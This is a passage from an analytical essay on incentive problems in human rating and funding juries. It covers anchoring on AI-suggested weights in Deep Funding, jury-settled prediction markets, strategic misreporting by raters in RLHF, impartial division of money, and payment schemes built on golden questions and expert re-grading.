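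Another builder trained a model on the 162 jury weights that the organisers had published for the dependencies of three projects. The model started from the AI's weights and learned only how jurors had corrected them. Even so, a dependency's rank on the AI's list accounted for 60% of the model's predictive power. The builder called the model "essentially a rank-calibrator" and said that starting independently of the AI's list might have produced something quite different.

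The arrangement is circular. Jurors see weights assigned by an AI model and change a few of them, and builders competing to predict the result do best by starting from the same weights. A builder's model may therefore agree with the jury because it captured human judgment or only because it started from the same numbers as the jurors.

Psychologists call this pull towards a suggested number anchoring. In a simple model, a juror lands somewhere between the suggestion and her own view:

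reported weight = a × suggestion + (1 − a) × own view

Suppose jurors would give a dependency 20% on their own, the AI suggests 40%, and a is 0.6. The jurors then report 32%, and adding more jurors doesn't change that. A builder who copies the AI is off by 8 points, while one who submits the jurors' own 20% is off by 12. Copying the AI gives the smaller error whenever a is greater than one half.

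The organisers could measure *a* by showing different suggestions to randomly chosen jurors. If half saw 40% and answered 32%, and the other half saw 10% and answered 14%, then *a* would be 18/30, or 0.6. The same formula would then give 20% as the jurors' own view. Niemerg reports no such test.

Maintainers may also leave a weight alone because they think it is right, and they did change some weights. In the published answers for one project, three dependencies tied at exactly 20% each, which looks like something a person typed. If the error that Anas reported is the total for the three projects, jurors moved about 17% of the AI-assigned weight in an average project.

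The scores published since then do not establish how well any model predicts jurors. About a week before the contest closed, the organisers released the jurors' answers for the three projects that determined the public leaderboard. Anas copied them into the submission. Another builder studied where an earlier model had gone wrong and rewrote the instructions for an AI model, and the error fell from 0.36 to 0.075. Only answers the organisers kept back can show whether such models work on other projects.

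Later posts in the thread report problems with the main projects too. One builder found the jury's signal even sparser and weaker than in the trial. Another found a slightly negative correlation between the jury's weights and how heavily other projects depended on each project, because jurors gave high marks to specifications and finished programs that nothing else is built on. The organisers planned to settle the $350,000 round after GG25, Gitcoin's next funding round, but they do not appear to have published a final division of the money.

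### Compulsory judging and live sessions

Niemerg mainly proposes that no project receive money until someone associated with it has completed the jury questions. He considers this fair because the projects benefit from the system, and it would bring in people who know the software. Ninety-eight jurors making ten comparisons each would produce 980 comparisons. The organisers reported about 200 comparisons of main projects in their update, so the average per project would rise from about four to 20.

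The rule would give each project a reason to finish the questions but no reason to answer them well. A maintainer who accepts every suggestion in ten minutes would qualify just like one who thinks for four hours. The fund could get five times as many comparisons, but with an even stronger bias towards the AI's ranking. Every juror would also have a stake in the result. Some useful projects would lose their money because a volunteer was ill or too busy, whereas Gasquez wants a system that can fund projects whether or not they take part. He suggests paying maintainers for their comparisons.

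To check quality, the organisers have a committee of three read the jurors' written reasons and accept only comparisons with a strong rationale. If eligibility depended on passing that check, jurors could no longer qualify just by clicking through. But the committee would partly be judging how well jurors write, and a chatbot can write a persuasive reason for any choice.

Live sessions make careless answers harder to give. Niemerg thinks they produced his best data, because maintainers needed to talk through what "impact" meant before they could put numbers on it. He also says the method does not scale. That is probably true for a system meant to cover thousands of projects, but one person could spend an hour with each of the 98 in less than three working weeks.

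A greater worry is that one organiser, Mehta, led the sessions. He also sits on the committee that accepts or rejects comparisons. If his explanations steer maintainers towards certain kinds of software, the bias will run the same way in every session, so adding sessions will not average it out. Using several interviewers, each with a random selection of projects, would at least make such an effect visible.

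### Markets settled by a sampled jury

In GG24, the organisers based each project's share of the fund on the price of its token in a prediction market. Each token eventually pays out according to the weight that jurors give the project. If jurors give a project 5%, its token pays five cents, so a trader who expects that result can profit by buying it at three cents.

Yeung and colleagues explain why the price might be better than the jury. A small jury's estimate has three parts:

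jurors' estimate = true weight + bias + chance error

Traders cannot foresee the chance error, so the price should not reflect it. They would price in any bias they knew about, which is why Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends. That could keep the quirks of particular jurors out of the price, but not a bias that everyone can see, and anybody with an ENS name can read Verdict's suggestions. If a project deserves 10% and jurors who have seen the suggestion will say 15%, an informed trader buys at any price below 15 cents. The market then reproduces the jurors' mistake and pays traders for predicting it.

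A market can also help a small jury cover many questions. If jurors will judge only some dependencies, and traders don't know which, the traders have a reason to price all of them correctly. This argument assumes that the organisers choose the sample at random. But Yeung and colleagues also want jurors to examine projects whose prices swing sharply or whose value somebody pays to have checked, and according to Gitcoin's page for the round, a juror's judgment can override the market when volatility is high or manipulation is suspected. A sample of disputed projects is less informative about undisputed ones than a random sample would be.

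The market fixes one fault of the contest by making every extra guess cost money. In the contest, a builder could enter many different models and collect a prize for whichever won. The notes for an episode of the podcast GreenPill (2025) mention a friendly attack on the pilot by someone posing as several participants.

In the trial, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of the ten builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a minor loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 for people to trade against and got back about $38,000. They describe the loss of about $6,000 as the price of information, which assumes that the final prices were closer to the jurors' answers than the starting weights were. Their update gives no figures to test that assumption, although the test needs only the starting weights, the final prices and the jurors' answers.

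Thin trading makes the prices hard to trust. When the organisers wrote their GG24 update, builders had placed only $1,500 in trades, and no project's weight was higher than 3.3%. Those prices probably reflected the model that had set the starting weights more than anything traders knew. The organisers say that prices barely move when there is too much money to trade against, and swing wildly when there is too little.

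A project could also raise its grant by buying its own tokens shortly before the end. The organisers reply that anyone who does this loses money to better-informed traders when the jury's answers arrive. That deters a project only if the loss exceeds the extra grant. Suppose a project worth 1% spends $1,000 on its own tokens at an average of 1.5 cents and pushes its price to 2%. When the tokens pay one cent each, the project loses $333, but its grant has grown by $3,500. Gasquez raises the same danger, which is greatest when few other traders are watching.

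Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes a later experiment with a simpler kind of judge. There were 16 real-money markets on one man's opinion of films, and his own verified ratings settled five of them. The process ran from start to finish, and traders could collect their winnings. But those markets were meant to predict the man's ratings themselves, whereas the Deep Funding jurors' ratios are only an estimate of what a project is worth.

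Gasquez also asks why the fund needs a market once it has enough comparisons to settle one, since it could pay projects according to those comparisons. The organisers could test whether the market is needed by holding back half of the jury's answers and fitting weights directly to the other half. If those weights predict the held-back answers as well as the market does, the money spent on running the market would be better spent on paying jurors.

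## Raters with a stake in the result

The Deep Funding jurors received none of the money their answers were meant to divide. If every funded project had to supply a juror, as Niemerg proposes, each juror would gain or lose from the result. A rater with such a stake may study the outputs carefully and still submit false grades, because honest ones would cost her money. A rater can also have a stake without owning any of the outputs, for example if she wants a model trained on her grades to share her opinions.

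### Why a fixed sum rewards marking rivals down

Suppose three outputs share $900 in proportion to their grades. If the only rater gives each output 6 points, each maker gets $300. If she favours the first output, she can leave its grade at 6 and give the other two 3 each. The first output then has half of the 12 points, so its maker gets $450.

Raising the favourite's grade would help its maker less than lowering the rivals' grades. If the scale ends at 10, giving the first output 10 and leaving both rivals at 6 brings its maker only $409, while giving both rivals zero brings its maker the whole $900.

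Marking rivals down raises the favourite's payment only because the total is fixed. If the fund paid $50 per point instead, outputs with 6 points would still earn $300 each, but lowering the rivals' grades would not increase the favourite's payment. The rater could still inflate the favourite's own grade, and the fund would not know its total cost in advance.

A larger panel reduces one rater's influence. If nine honest raters give all three outputs 6, and a tenth gives the favourite 6 but its two rivals 3, the rivals' averages fall to 5.7 and the favourite's maker gets $310. That is only $10 more than if all ten had rated honestly, but the biased rater still has no financial reason to be honest.

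The problem is worse when the makers grade one another. Suppose honest grades would be 9, 6 and 3, which would pay $450, $300 and $150. Each maker gains by marking the other two down, whatever grades the others give. If all three give their rivals the lowest grade of 1, each receives $300. The best maker loses $150, the worst gains $150, and the grades contain no information about quality.

### When people grade their competitors

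Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm ran a laboratory experiment to test whether people do this (*Tournaments and Office Politics*, 2007; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010). They divided 160 students into groups of eight and gave them half an hour to print letters, address envelopes by hand and fill them. Each student then counted the envelopes in each of the other students' boxes and rated the quality of one, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. A US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, later counted and rated all the envelopes.

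Students earned $1 for each envelope, multiplied by its quality rating. In some groups, the student with the highest quality-adjusted output also won $25. In one version, only the experimenter's assessment decided who won the prize. In the other, the students' assessments counted too, so a student could improve her chance of winning by underrating her rivals. The table gives the averages per student.

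| Payment | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| $25 prize, experimenter decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 prize, students' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their ratings affected the prize, students credited one another with about 21% less output than the letter carrier did. Fewer than half of their counts were correct, compared with almost 80% when there was no prize. Nine of the counts recorded a rival's output as zero. Students undercounted most when the rival had made more envelopes than they had, so the best workers lost the most credit.

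The prize made students work harder only when they could not influence who won it. When they could, they made fewer envelopes than students who had no prize to compete for. Only 60% of them said they had expected others to report their output correctly. Once Carpenter and colleagues took these expectations into account, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared, which suggests that students worked less because they expected unfair ratings. However, the students answered this question at the end of the session, so some who had done badly may have been making excuses.

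Competition also seemed to affect ratings that could not change anyone's pay. When the experimenter alone decided the prize, students still undervalued their rivals' output by almost one envelope, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the undervaluing to an emotional response to competition, which they estimate accounts for 47% of the bias found when ratings did affect pay. If so, preventing people's ratings of rivals from affecting their own pay may remove only about half of the bias.

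A second experiment used work whose quality is harder to measure. According to Social Science Space, 144 participants played an "Art Exhibition Game" in a laboratory. They drew images, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's work without knowing whose it was. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) found in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* that competition made the images more varied but led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. To check the reviews, the researchers collected 23,627 evaluations from outsiders. Competition did not make the images significantly more creative. Times Higher Education reported that reviewers rejected more work under competition without raising the quality of what they accepted, probably because they also turned down good images.

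These results apply most directly to allocation pools in which makers judge one another. Model outputs probably leave more room for biased grading than envelopes do, because a low quality rating is easier to defend than a false count. Carpenter and colleagues' estimates fit this. When ratings counted, students understated the quality of a rival who had made the same number of envelopes by about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale, but their counts of such a rival's envelopes were close to correct.

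The effect may be smaller in a proportional pool. The $25 prize was more than twice what a student typically earned from the envelopes, and one person received all of it. In a proportional pool with 98 projects, a rater would gain much less by marking down one rival. Most RLHF raters have no output of their own in the comparison, so neither experiment is evidence that they mark anything down. The nearest case in commercial rating would be a reviewer who competes for tasks with the raters whose work she checks.

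### Exaggerated scores, means and medians

A rater who wants to influence a model may exaggerate her real opinion. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall score towards her own, more moderate rating. They also cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain so that their forecasts carry more weight in a combined prediction. They assume that raters in model training behave the same way.

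Suppose four raters give an answer 5, 6, 6 and 7, and a fifth thinks it deserves 8. An honest score of 8 makes the mean 6.4. If she reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.8, closer to her own view. The median, the middle score when all five are in order, is 6 in both cases. She can move a median only by reporting a score on the opposite side of it from her own view, which moves it further from the score she wants.

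Raters who only choose between two answers can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater whose score for a brief answer is 1 higher than for a detailed one would choose the brief one about 73% of the time over many similar pairs. If she chooses it every time, her preference looks much stronger in the training data. In a group of ten where the other nine raters' choices split evenly, she raises the brief answers' share from 52.3% to 55%.

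The median gives less protection when a rater wants the highest possible score for her own project. If the others give it 5, 6, 7 and 8 and she thinks it deserves a 5, reporting 5 would make the median 6, but reporting 10 makes it 7. The median limits her influence to the gap between the others' two middle scores, but it does not give her a reason to be honest.

Medians also have to be rescaled to divide a fixed sum, so raters can again profit by marking rivals down. Suppose projects A and C have medians of 6, and four raters give project B scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. A fifth rater, who has a stake in A, thinks B deserves 7. If she gives it 7, B's median is 7 and A receives $284 of a $900 pool. If she gives it zero, B's median falls to 5 and A receives $318.

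Groups of raters can exploit the median as well. It resists a dishonest minority better than the mean does, but it is less resistant to a dishonest majority. If two of five raters agree to give an answer 10 and the other three give it 6, the mean is 7.6 and the median stays at 6. If three agree to give it 10 and the other two give it 6, the mean rises to 8.4 and the median to 10.

Even when every rater is honest, the median discards some of the information in the scores. If raters' errors follow a bell curve, a large group needs about 57% more raters for its median to be as precise as its mean. Those extra raters use up part of a fixed task budget, so the employer can get fewer items graded.

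### Giving accurate raters more influence

Hao and Duan consider raters who rate the system's outputs repeatedly, for example once a week, and who want as much influence over the system as possible. Taking the median no longer keeps such raters honest, because each wants the system to adopt her score. In theory, they all settle on a common number, which need not match what any of them thinks. Taking the mean has a different fault, because it never identifies the most accurate rater.

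Their alternative starts by giving every rater the same weight. In each round, raters state how likely it is that one response is better than another. The system then waits to learn which response its customers preferred, scored as 1 or 0, and updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × her average squared error)

The parameter α sets how fast the system penalises mistakes. A rater who believes that the first response has a 70% chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. If all her comparisons were like this one, honest reporting would leave her with about three times the weight that exaggeration would.

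They prove that a rater gains the most influence under this rule by being honest, and that the average gap between the system's error and the best rater's error shrinks towards zero. Their simulations support the proof but use random numbers for both the raters' preferences and the customers' choices, so they cannot show how real raters would behave.

The rule needs reliable information about what customers preferred, which an employer may not have. It also treats a rater's own preference as a prediction of what customers prefer. If she sincerely dislikes what most customers like, saying so would reduce her weight, so she would do better to report what she expects the majority to choose. A rater who cares more about the finished model than about her weight could be honest for 99 rounds, then use the weight she has built up to push her own view in the last one.

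### The price of a strategyproof rule

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether RLHF could be strategyproof without paying raters for honesty. They assume that each rater cares about how the trained model behaves, and that the developer wants the behaviour that raters value most on average.

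One of their examples has two raters and two possible styles of answer. To make it concrete, suppose the first rater values only brevity and the second values only sources. Style A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the developer chooses A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity. A's reported total then falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer chooses B. The first rater now gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0 instead of 0.5.

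Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods are open to this kind of manipulation. For one method, they prove that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost worthless in the worst case. The rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains influence over the features that do matter.

A strategyproof rule can do just as badly. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting, which implies that such a rule must either follow one fixed rater or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose a rule follows one of ten raters. Her favourite behaviour might be worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine, while another behaviour is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks her favourite, which has an average value of 0.1, even though the other behaviour's average is nearly 1. A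 rule limited to two options may do no better, because both could be nearly worthless to everybody.

With k raters, a strategyproof rule can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average value, though it may do much better when raters mostly agree. A majority vote on a single pair of outputs gives raters no reason to vote dishonestly, since voting for the output they like less can only help it win. That incentive returns when training a model, because training combines many such votes to choose among a huge number of possible behaviours.

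To get a better result, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. Their Pessimistic Median of MLEs works as follows:

1. From each rater's comparisons, the developer estimates how much she values each feature of an answer, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the raters' values.
3. The developer works out how well each possible behaviour would do under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow, and picks the behaviour that does best.

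The method assumes that a model can have any combination of features, so that it could, for example, be as brief as possible and still cite every source. This assumption rules out the conflict that made lying worthwhile in the two-rater example. If the estimates are exact and the number of raters is odd, the rule amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. A rater then has no reason to misstate whether she wants more or less of a feature.

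A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. If six raters slightly prefer short answers and five badly need detail, the model will give short answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss from using the median shrinks as the number of raters grows. Their result requires the median opinion to approach the average, which does not happen if a large minority still feels much more strongly than the majority as raters are added.

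The method also needs a lot of grading. If d is the number of features and each of k raters makes n comparisons, the upper limit on the loss grows roughly in line with

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first part of the limit on the loss comes from using the median, and the second comes from errors in estimating what raters value. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first part by about 29%, but each rater must then make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The real loss may be well below this limit, but an employer with a fixed task budget could not rely on the guarantee.

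### Keeping a rater's report away from her own share

When the raters will share the money themselves, the organiser can use a rule that stops their reports from affecting their own shares. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, studied such rules for cases like partners dividing a profit. Each person states how much the others deserve relative to one another and says nothing about herself. Her share depends only on what the others report. If everyone's reports fit a single division of the money, the rule must choose that division.

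For three people, only one rule meets these conditions:

Ana's share = 1 / (1 + Chi's claim relative to Ana's, according to Ben + Ben's claim relative to Ana's, according to Chi)

Ben's and Chi's shares follow the same pattern. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi divide $900. Ana says that Ben deserves twice as much as Chi, while Ben and Chi each say the other two deserve equal amounts. Ana gets $300, Ben $360 and Chi $225. Ana's report affected Ben's and Chi's shares, but she would have received $300 whatever she said. The shares add up to $885, so $15 is left over. De Clippel and colleagues prove that with three people, some money is always left over unless the reports are consistent.

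Four or more people can divide the full sum. The organiser splits the money into equal parts and assigns one to each person. The others divide each part without using the opinion of the person it is assigned to, who receives what remains. Suppose Dan joins the group, and Ana says that Ben deserves twice as much as Chi or Dan, while the others rate everyone equally. One version of the method, which averages the reported ratios, pays Ana $225, Ben $263, and Chi and Dan $206 each.

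The summary of a later talk, *A New Approach to Impartial Division* (2019), describes another method that always distributes all the money. When the reports agree, its result is close to the division they imply but may not match it exactly.

Applying impartial division to a large pool would take more judging than Deep Funding asked for. De Clippel and colleagues' method requires at least two other people to evaluate both members of every pair. Ninety-eight projects form 4,753 pairs, so the organisers would need at least 9,506 judgments. If each of 98 maintainers compared ten projects with one another, they would produce only 4,410. Each would have to judge at least 15 projects, even if the organisers assigned them so that no pair was judged more often than necessary.

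The rule removes the financial reason to mark rivals down, but it does not reward careful judgement. Ana gets the same amount whether she spends four hours on her report, rates everyone equal in ten seconds, or lies. If she dislikes Chi, or if competition itself makes her harsh, as it apparently did with some of the students with the envelopes, she can give Chi a low share without losing any money.

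### Raters who help one another

Impartial division also allows two people to make a deal. In the four-person example, suppose Ben now returns the favour and says that Ana deserves twice as much as Chi or Dan. Ana and Ben then get $263 each, and Chi and Dan get $187 each. Neither Ana nor Ben has affected their own share, but each has gained $38 from the other's report. The organiser cannot tell from the reports whether they made a deal or sincerely admire each other's work.

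Assigning projects at random makes such deals harder to carry out. If each of 98 maintainers judged ten randomly chosen projects from the other 97, two allies would have about a 1% chance of each being assigned the other's project. Verdict let jurors choose three of their ten projects, so allies could have chosen each other. Random assignment does less to stop a large group, because its members would often be assigned one another's work.

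Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a harder case, in which most raters may be dishonest and may coordinate their answers. They show that the employer must then rate some items herself. Otherwise, the dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' pattern of ratings with the items shuffled, and she could not tell from the ratings which group was honest.

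The solution is to look for large groups of raters who favour the same items. If at least 30% of raters are reliable, no more than three separate groups can be as large as the reliable one. After the raters have finished, the employer grades a small random sample of items and trusts the group whose ratings best match hers. The method also limits how many items each rater can place at the top. Without that limit, a rater who gave half the items the highest score and the rest the lowest would have more influence than an honest rater who found only a tenth of them good.

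The number of ratings the employer must make herself does not grow with the number of items. To find a set of items whose average quality is at most 0.1 below that of the true top tenth, on a scale from 0 to 1, she would need to make on the order of 1,000 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. But by the same calculation, each rater would have to make about 3.7 million ratings if 30% of raters are reliable. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this number could probably be reduced. The guarantee also holds only if reliable raters make independent errors, so it does not cover honest raters who all take the same shortcut.

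## Testing raters with known answers

The method of Steinhardt and colleagues works only because the employer grades some items herself. Employers can also use known answers to check how carefully each rater works and set pay accordingly. They can mix items with known answers into the work or have an expert re-grade a sample of it. They can also show a rater the same item twice and compare the two grades, which requires no known answer.

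### Golden questions, expert re-grading and repeated items

A golden question is an ordinary-looking item whose answer the employer already knows. The check has four steps:

1. The employer chooses items on which careful people would almost all agree.
2. The employer mixes them into the rater's batch without marking them.
3. The employer compares her grades on these items with the answer key.
4. The share she gets right decides whether she earns a bonus or stays on the project.

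In the coin-flip model, a rater with care rate η passes each golden question with probability (1 + η)/2, so a score of 90% implies a care rate of 80%.

Raters beat this check by recognising the golden questions, which is easiest when the employer has only a few. If 50 raters grade different items but all receive the same 20 golden questions, they can compare their items and look for the ones they share. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on golden questions, cite earlier research on such attacks and recommend using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

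Expert re-grading begins after the rater has finished. The employer draws a random sample of her grades, an expert grades the same items, and the employer counts how often the two agree. The rater cannot save her effort for the checked items, because the employer has not yet chosen them. But on questions of preference, a careful rater will often disagree with a careful expert. If a share p of careful raters would choose output A, and the expert would choose it with probability p_e, then

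P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

When p and p_e are both 80%, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 68% of the time. A rater with a care rate of 80% agrees almost as often, at 64.4%. Raters can beat this check by learning the expert's tastes.

To test self-consistency, the employer repeats a random sample of items and counts how often the rater's two answers match. In the paper that introduced the care rate, Liu and colleagues allow for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. If a careful rater contradicts herself on 5% of repeated items, a rater with a care rate of 80% does so on 14%, and a rater who flips a coin for every answer does so on 50%.

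The table uses these invented figures to compare a fully careful rater with one whose care rate is 80%. The last column gives the number of checks the employer needs to reduce the chance of mistaking either rater for the other to about 10%.

| Check | Passed at full care | Passed at 80% care | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions with certain answers | 100% | 90% | 22 |
| Same item shown twice | 95% | 86% | about 65 |
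| Expert re-grading, opinion split 80–20 | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,100 |

Liu and colleagues made a similar calculation for four collections of real comparisons. In three of them, an employer would have to re-grade at least 100 to 500 items per rater to bring errors down to a reasonable level, even with a test based on the true split of opinion on every item. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear answer. If a rater grades 1,000 items a week, a weekly check would mean re-grading a few hundred of them. An employer who can afford that many expert grades could hire the experts to do the rating, but would then need a way to check the experts' work.

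Repeated items did better than expert re-grading over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where opinion was almost evenly divided. But this advantage depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent on repeated items, so she would win any consistency bonus over the careful rater in the table. Golden questions can catch her if the right answer is often the shorter one.

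### Choosing golden questions that raters cannot spot

A golden question needs a near-certain answer, because close questions do little to distinguish careful raters from those who answer at random. Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another. The employer selects the items with estimates closest to 0 or 100%, and experts remove any doubtful ones. They tried this on six collections of comparisons, most of them graded by people. In most collections, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the items in the tenth with the most extreme estimates.

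The method is cheap, but it selects questions that are easy for an AI model, so a rater who asks a chatbot will probably pass. The answer key can also reproduce the model's faults. If the reward model overrates long answers, the key will favour them too, and raters who just pick the longer answer will appear careful.

Golden questions also have to resemble the other items in format and content. A rater who can recognise them can answer them carefully and skim everything else, and the employer then learns little from her score about the rest of her work.

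Liu and colleagues tested whether checks work better when disguised, in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Two of each rater's nine comparisons were checks. For 45 raters, these were golden questions on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line identifying them as attention checks and telling the rater which response to select. The remaining seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, and the researchers measured quality by raters' accuracy on these.

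| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both checks | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions separated better raters from worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts. But the two gaps differ by only about four percentage points, or less than a third of one question out of seven. With 45 raters in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Two questions also make a weak test, since a rater who flips a coin will pass both a quarter of the time.

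Liu and colleagues suggest that disguised questions may also make people more careful. The gaps cannot show this, because people who are already careful are more likely to pass the checks. Comparing the average accuracy of the two full groups would be a better test.

### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

An employer with a score for each rater can pay a fixed bonus to everyone above a cut-off (a threshold bonus) or raise pay in proportion to the score (linear payment). Liu and colleagues compare the two by the employer's loss, meaning the shortfall from the first-best, in which the employer can observe care directly. With n checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to

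threshold bonus: 1/√(n log n)

linear payment: 1/n

Going from 25 to 100 checked items therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4 under a threshold bonus and 4 under linear payment. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. These rates don't give the size of the loss, so a threshold bonus could still produce a smaller loss for a particular number of checks.

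The loss arises because raters dislike risk, and even a careful rater sometimes gets a bad score by chance. Suppose linear pay gives a rater $100 times the share of checks she passes, and she passes 90% on average. Her pay typically varies by about $6 either way with 25 checks and by $3 with 100. For small risks, the loss grows roughly with the square of this variation, so halving the variation cuts the loss to about a quarter.

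Under a threshold bonus, more checks make the test more accurate, which lets a rater work closer to the cut-off. She saves effort until doing so puts the bonus in real danger, and some of that danger remains even if the employer raises the cut-off to restore her care rate. Leaving constants aside, her chance of missing the bonus with n checks is 1/√(n log n), or about 11% with 25 checks and 5% with 100. If she instead kept her care rate fixed above the cut-off, that chance would fall exponentially as the checks increased.

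These results depend on several assumptions. The rater dislikes risk, and each further step in care takes her at least as much effort as the one before and adds at most as much value for the employer. She takes the same care over checked and unchecked items. The ideal care rate lies between 0 and 100%, and she can choose any rate in that range. The employer knows enough about her preferences to predict how she will respond to a payment rule, and can vary her pay widely enough to reward any level of effort.

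The last assumption is a serious limitation. If a rater does not mind risk, linear payment in theory removes the loss entirely and one check is enough, but the formula can leave a low-scoring rater owing the employer money. In the earlier example, the rater's ideal care rate was 60%, at a cost to her of $36. She will choose that rate only if her pay rises by $2.40 for every percentage point of her golden-question score. She then scores 80% on average, so paying her $36 requires a formula of $2.40 per point minus $156. Under that formula, a rater who flips a coin and scores 50% would owe the employer $36.

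A platform could hardly collect that money. But without the deduction, the employer would pay $192 for work worth $72. As a compromise, the employer could pay nothing for scores up to 64% and $2.40 for each point above that. With enough checks, the rater would earn about $38 at a care rate of 60% and almost nothing if she guessed.

Threshold bonuses have a different practical advantage, according to Liu and colleagues. They let the employer know roughly what quality to expect, which linear payment doesn't guarantee, because the rater's care rate settles close to the cut-off when there are many checks.

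Making each check more informative can reduce the loss as much as adding checks. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the loss under linear payment is proportional to

(1 − c²η²) / (c²n)

Here η is the ideal care rate and c measures how strongly the chance of passing depends on care. In the earlier table, c is 1 for golden questions, 0.9 for repeated items and 0.36 for expert re-grading. At an ideal care rate of 60%, ten golden questions are worth as much as about 14 repeated items or 115 expert re-grades.

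### When effort comes in steps

Liu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, who studied workers with only a few possible levels of effort. For such workers, a threshold bonus is the best rule, and the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of checks. A worker who eases off has to drop a full level, which is much easier to detect than a slight reduction.

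The faster rate applies to a less ambitious target. Suppose the rater whose ideal care rate is 60% could choose only a care rate of 0, 50 or 100%. The best of these, 50%, leaves a surplus of $35 instead of $36, but a moderate number of checks would distinguish it from no care. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous care rate more realistic, since a rater can always skim one more item.

*Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (Frangias, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that an employer needs only a few checks when effort is all or nothing. Raters compare pairs of items so that the employer can rank the whole set. The employer secretly verifies some of the pairs and pays a rater only if she gets all of the verified pairs right. Raters who make an effort usually become "good" and answer everything correctly. The others follow a random ranking, so they have a 50% chance of passing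 each check.

If ten of 100 raters answer at random, nine checks leave at most a 2% chance that any of them passes them all. If 1,000 of 10,000 raters answer at random, 16 checks keep that chance below 2%. The employer can use the same pairs for everyone, so it verifies only nine or 16 comparisons in total.

No two verified pairs may share an item. If a rater follows a single ranking and puts A above B and B above C, she must also put A above C, so checking A against C would add no information.

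This design has two weaknesses that the model does not account for. First, careful people make mistakes. A rater who is right on 95% of checks passes all nine only 63% of the time, so more than a third of such raters would go unpaid. Frangias and colleagues find in simulations that slightly higher payments can make up for some errors in their assumptions, but that does not help a careful rater who goes unpaid. Second, if every rater receives the same verified pairs, raters can identify them by comparing the pairs they were given.

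### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key penalises raters who get the item right. Suppose a batch contains 20 golden questions, a rater needs 18 correct answers for a bonus, and an accurate rater gets each one right 95% of the time. With a correct key, she has a 92% chance of earning the bonus. If the key is wrong on two questions, her chance falls to 43%, while a rater who makes the same two mistakes as the person who wrote the key still has a 92% chance.

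Errors in the answer key lower an accurate rater's expected score but not a coin-flipper's, because a coin-flipper matches a wrong answer as often as a right one. The errors therefore narrow the gap in scores between accurate raters and guessers. Raters also learn to give the expected answer rather than the one they think is right, as in the case of the Outlier worker marked down by a reviewer who did not know the subject.

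Answer keys are hardest to get right for difficult material, where experts disagree, as the two graph theory graders in *GTBench* did. Easy golden questions are less likely to have wrong keys, but employers need difficult ones to test experts on difficult work.

Raters' answers can help find errors in the answer key. If raters who do well on other questions mostly fail one, the employer should have someone check its key before reducing anyone's pay. Changing the key to match the majority without checking would be a mistake, since the raters may have fallen for the same convincing error. Letting raters appeal also helps correct errors, provided the person who hears the appeal knows the subject.

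### When an AI suggests the grade

On some rating jobs, an AI model suggests a grade and the rater confirms or corrects it. The more accurate the suggestions are, the less a rater gains by checking them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write the accuracy of the final grade as

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong and q is the chance that the rater then corrects it. If she makes no effort and q is zero, accuracy is still 1 − p. Her effort affects the result only on the few items that the AI gets wrong.

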